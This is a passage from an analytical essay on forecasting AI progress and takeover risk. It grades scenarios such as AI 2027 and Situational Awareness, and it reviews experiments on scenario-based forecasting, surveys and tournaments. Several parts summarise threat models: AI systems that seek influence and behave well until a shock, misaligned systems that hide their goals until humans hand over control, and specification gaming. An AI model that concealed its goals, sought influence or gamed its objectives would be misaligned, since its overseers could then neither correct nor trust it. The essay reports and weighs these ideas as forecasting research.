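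The second half of the essay has fewer trends to extrapolate. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year or less, China to steal American secrets, and the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, much as it ran the Manhattan Project. A reader can accept his trend lines and reject all of these predictions. AI 2027 starts from similar trends and also includes a race with China, but the two works disagree about the race, and the trends can't settle which is right. Aschenbrenner concludes that America must keep its lead, whereas in AI 2027 the fear of losing that lead drives OpenBrain towards disaster.

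The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* tells two stories without dates, companies or characters. In the first, AI makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes without preventing more crime. As institutions hand more decisions to such systems, people slowly lose the ability to steer society. In the second, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helps them score well. These systems behave well until a war or some other shock sets off failures that people can't recover from.

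Each of these stories illustrates a mechanism, but the argument doesn't depend on the story. Specification gaming, like that of the boat-racing agent, is already a small example of the first mechanism. Whether society would notice and correct such failures remains open, and neither story is evidence on that. The stories' lack of detail also makes them harder to disprove. Events can prove AI 2027 wrong month by month, but someone who expects Christiano's slow loss of control could go on expecting it for decades.

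### What detail does to a probability

Probability theory penalises detail. For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Even if each step were 90 percent likely, the probability would be only about 35 percent.

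People often judge a scenario more probable when it includes more detail, as Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983. The year before, they had questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average was 0.14 percent for the first event and 0.47 percent for the second, although the second can't happen without the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason why relations might break down. A good scenario writer supplies such a reason at every step, so readers can become more confident in the story even though each added step makes it less probable.

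AI 2027 accepts the rule. Lifland, who co-wrote it, says that many of the details are individually unlikely and that the team tried to be as plausible as they could at that level of detail. He also explains why they couldn't just write down the most likely outcome for each month. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. In any one month it probably won't happen, but the chance of it happening at least once in three years is 67 percent. A story made up only of the most likely outcomes would therefore be too uneventful, so a realistic one has to include some unlikely events.

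Critics of scenarios can also misuse multiplication. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and pointed out that an even chance at each would leave him with about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump's win doesn't prove that figure wrong, but surviving the first stages was evidence that he would survive the later ones. A critic who lists ten steps to an AI takeover has to ask how likely the tenth is if the first nine have already happened, and check that a takeover needs all ten.

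### Many stories with one ending

Defenders of scenarios usually reply to that last condition by pointing out that many different stories can lead to the same outcome, so showing that one is improbable doesn't show that the outcome is. If twenty mutually exclusive takeover stories each have a probability of 2 percent, together they give takeover a probability of 40 percent. Proving that one of them can't happen lowers the total only to about 39 percent, provided the other possibilities keep their relative odds.

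Lifland makes this reply about the race ending. That ending uses a biological weapon, but he thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems that run everything. Better defences against disease would then save nobody, because the systems could find another way.

The reply answers objections to a detail, but not objections to a premise that the stories share. If all twenty stories need AI systems with harmful goals, evidence against that premise makes all of them less probable. In AI 2027, the shared premises are that the systems are misaligned, that they hide it well enough, and that people hand over control. Those are the premises of the takeover argument, and telling the story doesn't make them more probable.

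Counting scenarios doesn't show how likely a takeover is. If pessimists wrote twenty stories in which AI takes over and optimists wrote twenty in which engineers notice the problem and fix it, that wouldn't make the two outcomes equally likely. Each story's probability has to come from outside the story. A scenario can, however, show whether its steps fit together. A critic who says that no possible route leads from today's AI to a takeover has to find the step in AI 2027 that couldn't happen.

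### Experiments on forecasters

In Mullins's retrospective study, about 30 percent of the claims she drew from old scenario reports succeeded, but such a figure can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and subjects involved, as an experiment can. Philip Tetlock ran an experiment on political experts and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In an exercise like those consultants give business clients, he had the experts imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's future added up to 158 percent.

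Their accuracy also fell, because they had raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen. The effect was worst among the specialists Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. Foxes could see how even the odd paths, which hedgehogs dismissed, might come about.

The loss of accuracy is partly due to the questions asked. Canada stayed together, so an exercise that made its break-up more vivid was bound to make forecasts less accurate. If Quebec had seceded, the same exercise might have seemed to help. But probabilities that add up to 158 percent are wrong whatever happens. An expert can correct them by dividing each one by 1.58, which turns 30 percent into 19 percent, but this requires a full list of the alternatives. Someone who reads a single AI scenario has no such list, so they can't check the total or make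 the correction.

The best test of training is a randomised experiment that Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) ran in a geopolitical forecasting tournament and reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, starting in September 2011, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone with knowledge of the crowd's forecasts, or in teams. Each training module took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then gave probabilities for events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could update their forecasts until a question closed.

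Volunteers with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were more accurate still. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a difference this large between them would arise by chance about 2.6 percent of the time. The table gives Brier scores for questions open for at least a month, as a simple average over the three ways of working. In this version of the score, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

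| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mostly in the first week, when forecasters knew least, and made almost no difference later. Probability training helped throughout. Mellers and colleagues dropped the scenario module in the second year, and forecasters with probability training again did better overall than untrained forecasters.

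The result supports storytelling less than it first appears to. The scenario module taught people to imagine more futures and to use decision trees, but it also warned them against predicting too much change, against incoherent scenarios, and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, which was the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The benefit could have come from the warnings alone. Similarly, the probability module taught people to use reference classes, but also to average several estimates, extrapolate trends and avoid overconfidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reference classes contributed. The questions were also about events a few months away, mostly of kinds that had happened before.

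### Experiments on people who receive scenarios

Most people who encounter an AI scenario didn't write it, and the studies closest to their situation come from business forecasting. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six products and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. One group had only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong versions. Each chart showed a constant demand of 125 units plus random noise, so the best forecast was always 125.

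Students without scenarios missed this by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios, 23.4 for those with strong ones, and 10.7 for forecasting software. Seeing a best case and a worst case didn't make students less overconfident either, and all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied. Goodwin and colleagues think that the students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest movement on the chart and ignored the other. If demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, and a random fluctuation looked like the start of a trend.

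Demand was random by design, so these scenarios contained no useful information and could only make forecasts worse or make no difference. A scenario by people who know the subject may contain facts that improve a forecast. But the experiment suggests that readers of AI scenarios may find a takeover story more convincing in a month of startling progress, and a stagnation story more convincing after a disappointing release, even when neither event is much evidence about the long run.

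Scenarios can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. According to Goodwin and colleagues, Schnaars and Topol found this in 1987 when they gave forecasters an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayim and Gönül gave people past data and a model's forecasts. Some people also received a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario or both, and scenarios again increased confidence. Other experiments, on subjects from personal decisions to Chicago's murder rate, had mixed results.

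None of these studies tested a long story about an unprecedented technology. Lifland says one reason for writing AI 2027 was that people are more likely to finish a scenario than an abstract argument, and that a scenario makes the danger feel more real to them. Scenarios are therefore a good way to get people to consider a possibility, but the experiments give some reason to think that readers will then overestimate its probability.

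### Scenarios for planning

Professional planners answer that their scenarios were never meant to be forecasts. The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described futures in which oil became scarce and expensive, and Shell is said to have coped better than its rivals when producers cut supplies in 1973. In the 1980s the planners considered a collapse of the Soviet Union that would make energy cheaper. They didn't call it likely, but Shell invested less in wells that would lose money if it happened. Such preparation can be worthwhile at a probability of 10 percent, so the planners don't need to know whether it is 10 or 20.

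In the most common version of the method, planners pick the two driving forces that seem most important and most uncertain and use them as the axes of a grid, with a different story in each corner. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* does something similar for AI. Its two variables are whether automated research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. It has five scenarios with two endings each, which makes it harder to mistake one story for the expected future than in AI 2027, where both endings follow from the same fast progress. CFG also cautions that rapid feedback loops in AI complicate the usual tools for long-range planning.

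There is little evidence that scenario planning works. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 sources and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that people often make about scenarios. Planners tend to cite a few classic corporate successes, such as Shell's, and nobody counts the companies that prepared for the wrong crisis. The review found only one study that measured the effect on an organisation's performance. It found that firms in British water supply and IT consulting that used scenarios had higher profits, but this may be because profitable firms have more money to spend on planners.

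The review found that scenarios often leave out the surprises they are supposed to prepare people for. Twenty studies of American national security mostly extended the worries of the day. In a comparison of 22 other scenario studies, none of those built on formal models included a sharp break with the past. The grid method can make this worse, because planners reject combinations that look inconsistent. Managers may also dismiss a scenario if they see no workable response to the threat, and a government that believes it can't slow down may dismiss an AI takeover scenario for the same reason.

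AI 2027 falls between the planning and forecasting traditions. It states that its goal is predictive accuracy, but also defends itself by comparison with war games about Taiwan, which are useful even if no war follows the script. Planners could count it a success even if it doesn't come true, for instance if it persuades a company to protect its models from theft. Forecasters would need it to include a probability, which planners traditionally leave out. The European Environment Agency's review reports that probabilities may help when the readers are many and diverse, but help less when the scenarios are rich and complex stories, and both conditions apply to a public scenario about AI.

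The review concludes that scenarios are most useful for finding robust strategies, which work reasonably well across many possible futures. People who disagree about how likely a takeover is could still agree on such a strategy. But the review found no retrospective study of whether organisations that used scenarios this way ended up with strategies that held up better.

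## How have recent AI forecasts of each kind fared?

The best-known study of older AI forecasts found little skill in them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years in the future. It reported that expert predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from earlier predictions that had already failed. A spreadsheet error also led it to report that expert predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree with her.

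According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, published forecasts may be biased toward early dates because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In most of the recent misses, though, AI improved faster than forecasters expected. In many cases, forecasters graded their own predictions.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

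The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, it calculated the actual pace of progress as a fraction of the pace in the story. The overall figure was about 65 percent.

The results varied a lot between measures. The authors expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. AI's contribution to research was behind, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its starting size.

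The grade also depended on choices the authors made. METR's 80 percent time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating. This gave 58 to 66 percent, lower than the mean of 75 percent and median of 84 percent they would have got by counting each prediction equally.

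They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would look impressive in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. Some of these predictions were easy to get right. For example, the story describes a company training its model to follow a written specification, which they concede companies already did when the story was published. They had also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 they thought the lead among American companies was two months at most. They had expected no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler in 2025 may be a counterexample.

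An independent reader has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions and reached a similar overall verdict. By spring 2026 the reader had marked 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and the other 22 as just emerging or not yet testable. Predictions about security were doing better than those about capabilities. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI was due to reach that level.

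The story's rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, so the acceleration would begin in December 2027.

Later gradings by the same authors were higher. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put this measure five months ahead of the story. That estimate relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it covers one company and depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

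Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. The 2025 story came closer on this point than the more careful model the same people built later. This is one uncertain outcome, so it is weak evidence for preferring stories to models.

### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through it with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He predicted growing excitement and revenue in 2023, models that cost over $100 million to train, and American restrictions on chip exports to China, which he expected in 2024 but which came in 2022. For 2025, he predicted that companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run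 for longer in what he called bureaucracies, which resemble today's teams of AI agents. He expected AI assistants to take off in 2026 without visibly affecting economic growth. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and by his account billions now do.

His largest miss was in politics, where he expected AI propaganda and censorship to grow so much that liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology by 2026. He was also too optimistic about how fast companies would build chip factories and end the chip shortage. He was right about AI agents, but he expected companies to train them on games such as Diplomacy, and they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research instead.

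Collier had no scoring rule, and many of the predictions were too vague to score with one. Kokotajlo says that his forecasts about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to show how wrong he was, and that he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. Other people also wrote in 2021 about the AI of 2026, but nobody interviews them about their mistakes. Kokotajlo's essay is well known today partly because so much of it came true.

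Outsiders have graded Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, in both cases with an AI model doing much of the research. A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after the essay, covers eight predictions:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | Models overtake college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026; computing power and algorithms improve at the stated rates; investment heads towards a trillion dollars |
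| Wrong | Open-source models fade |
| Open | AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027; the US government starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

The failed prediction matters to Aschenbrenner's argument because he wanted American companies to lock down their secrets to preserve a lasting lead. If free Chinese models are three to six months behind, as the grader found, secrecy gains much less time. A commenter replied that such a gap could still drive an arms race, so the evidence is stronger against his forecast about open models than against his geopolitics.

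A March 2026 review called revenue his clearest miss. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of the year, and the most generous estimate at the time of the review was $60 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the prediction was nearly right unless it meant a single company's revenue, in which case it was still too high.

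### Did the stories help?

All three scenarios did well where they extrapolated existing trends, such as growth in computing power, investment or revenue. Kokotajlo told Collier that he got his figure of trillions of parameters by extrapolating the growth in model size, using work by Cotra among others. The scenarios did worse where the outcome depended on choices by companies, governments or political movements. The chip restrictions are an exception, because Kokotajlo foresaw them when few people were discussing them.

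Kokotajlo also got some things right that he couldn't have extrapolated from trends. No graph in 2021 showed that chatbots would lead to models that reason in writing and then to agents. He worked this out by asking, at each stage, what the obvious next use of the technology would be. This is causal reasoning by someone who knows the technology well, and he could have presented the results as a list rather than a story.

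He says that writing out each year as a story made him consider questions he would otherwise have missed, such as what chatbots would say about their own feelings and whether companies would train them to deny having any. He predicted that companies would start with flat denials and later move to more nuanced answers, and he considers that prediction partly right. Stories may therefore help forecasters find questions even if they don't make the answers more accurate.

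Measuring what the stories contributed would require forecasts of the same quantities by people who used only the trends. The 2025 AI Digest survey, which asked hundreds of people about some of the same subjects, allows a rough comparison. Its median respondent expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of the year. The actual top score was 81 percent, lower than both the survey and AI 2027 had forecast. On revenue, the median respondent expected $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, while AI 2027 forecast $18 billion for OpenAI alone, which was much closer to the truth. But the comparison can't show that telling a story helped, because the survey opened months before AI 2027 came out and gave respondents an outdated revenue figure to start from.

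Assessments of AI 2027's accuracy have so far covered only the early part of its scenario. The misaligned AI, the oversight committee's vote and the takeover are all set in 2027 or later.

### Trends that forecasters only half trusted

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50 percent time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20 percent chance each to less than 15 hours and more than about 40 hours.

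This estimate was a compromise between two trends. The horizon would reach about 16 hours by the end of the year if it kept doubling every seven months, as it had since 2019, and about 33 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months, as more recent data suggested. Cotra wasn't sure that the faster rate was real, so she raised her estimate only part of the way toward 33 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Within two months of making her forecast, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast was too low. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models precisely, and she gave more weight to the hardest tasks. Of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer believed that agents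 would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their true horizon would then be over 100 hours.

Even the faster trend would have predicted a horizon of only about 7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, although that figure is inside METR's confidence interval. Cotra's revision is itself a forecast, and METR would need longer tasks to score it precisely.

Benjamin Todd made the same compromise. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that the best model would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026,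 but the best model reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster rate continued. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent as equal to a rise from 10 to 12, when at a steady rate of progress it is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts since then have been more accurate.

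Mixing a recent trend with an older, slower one was reasonable at the time, because Farmer and Lafond had found that longer records improve forecasts of technology costs, and short records in AI contain jumps that may not repeat. It was the wrong choice for forecasts of 2026, but one acceleration isn't enough evidence for always trusting the latest trend. Forecasters who always trust it will be badly wrong in the year that trend ends.

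Others changed their forecasts as the new data came in. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. The April change came partly from measurement, since he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. It also came partly from judgement, since he cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

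Forecasts of concrete tasks were closer. In January Cotra had also given AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, one would expect about five of the ten to be done by December. She checked them in August with help from two AI models and reported the results on Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably create a simple visual novel. It had also produced new mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not a well-written paper.

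That makes roughly four of the ten, with more than four months left. AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but she warned that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

### Surveys and tournaments

Epoch AI reviewed the AI Digest survey together with its organisers and the AI Futures Project. Starting in late 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

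| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
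| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. On average, 81 percent of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, close to the 80 percent the forecasters had aimed for. (Epoch later raised the OSWorld score from 66 to 73 percent, so the figure for that test may be slightly off.) Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. In their written reasons, some didn't extrapolate from existing scores, and many thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

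The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percent too low, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10 percent too high. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than either.

Revenue was the hardest quantity to forecast. Many respondents doubled or tripled the starting figure, in line with past growth, but that figure was several months old. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would still have given only $19 billion, because revenue grew nearly fivefold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also predicted only about half the actual revenue, but she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark.

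The other large test is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
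| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four failures are related, because anyone who didn't foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither was pessimistic about technology in general, since both underestimated the price of green hydrogen and greatly overestimated the amount of carbon capture. The typical forecaster failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the median forecast of the whole group did not clearly beat it.

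The typical forecaster also failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is a good forecast, but it would have been a terrible one for AI benchmarks. A method's overall score can therefore depend mainly on how many questions of each type the organisers asked.

Superforecasters also did worst in an earlier series of contests, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises the results. The best-calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Superforecasters earn the title mostly on political questions, where dramatic change is rare and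 cautious forecasts are usually right. The same caution may have hurt their forecasts about AI.

Surveyed experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Scott Alexander checked their predictions about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for Asterisk, and concluded that, taken together, they were "just right".

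### Who expected too little

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated the progress of the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the result yet. He had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

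Todd's evidence on revenue is more mixed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But his own median forecast for leading AI companies at the end of the year was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

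Grading a different set of forecasts can reverse the result. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, collects the loudest public predictions about AI. By September the site had resolved five, and four had predicted too much too soon, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to support a general conclusion, and the site picked them for being loud. Todd draws partly on panels whose members all answered the same questions in advance, which gives a much fairer sample of opinion.

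The choice of forecasters matters as well. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of his panel. Months earlier, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had correctly predicted 40 percent by the end of 2025. Most of those respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so critics could reasonably have suspected them of exaggerating. But respondents who expected human-level AI soon were not more accurate than the rest. Those who expected it after 2030 did slightly better on benchmarks, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

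### From benchmarks to the claims that matter

The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views about long-term risks to trust. So far it has not, because the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of catastrophic risk were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to repeat the test with questions that come due in 2030. For now, superforecasters' underestimation of AI benchmark results does not prove that they also underestimated the risk of takeover, which depends on the goals of AI systems and whether people can stop them.

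Three questions in the AI Digest survey came closer to measuring danger. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but forecasters' skill on benchmarks did not obviously carry over. The ratings also measure what a model could help someone do, and are little evidence of what it would do by itself.

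Forecasts of takeover itself are almost impossible to score from year to year. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 0.5 percent chance that humans would irreversibly lose control of some AI systems by December. If a more worried forecaster had said 5 percent, a year without such a loss would favour Cotra's forecast by a factor of 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. If both gave the same probabilities every year, it would take about 15 such years for that factor to reach two.

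Long-range timelines have a similar problem. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence that a panel of experts and superforecasters made in spring 2026. The organisers defined this as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least nine tenths of their tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the date with even odds falls between 2050 and 2065.

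The same panel has underestimated near-term AI progress. Its members expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to be three to three and a half hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round in which the median expert predicted a score of 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

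The median expert also predicted that the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or six to ten months at the rates METR has measured. These experts either expected the trend to slow sharply or did not use it.

This record is some reason to expect AGI sooner than 2050, but it can't show how much sooner. The panel's definition covers every kind of office work, including the judgement and dealings with other people that time horizons don't measure. AI 2027 is at the other extreme. In November its team gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. If such AI does arrive by then, the panel's median will have been more than twenty years too late. Its absence would be only mild evidence against the team's view, since they gave it roughly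 even odds.

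## Can a takeover probability be trusted when no reference class fits?

A forecast that nobody can score needs some other justification, and a probability alone doesn't provide one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Paul Christiano gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which a reader could take to mean 2 percent or 30.

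### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has basically three ways to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective judgement.

Induction needs a reference class. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might shift by 20 percent depending on which past data it uses, and insurers can tolerate that. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree. They think AI extinction is so unlike past events that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution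 give no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That claim is too strong, but Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 supports their view that such comparisons don't yield a usable number.

Deducing a probability requires a theory that people have reason to trust, and among extinction risks, only asteroid impacts have one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which lets them estimate how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI progress leads to a loss of control. Carlsmith's multiplication has the form of a deduction, but the six probabilities he multiplied were judgements.

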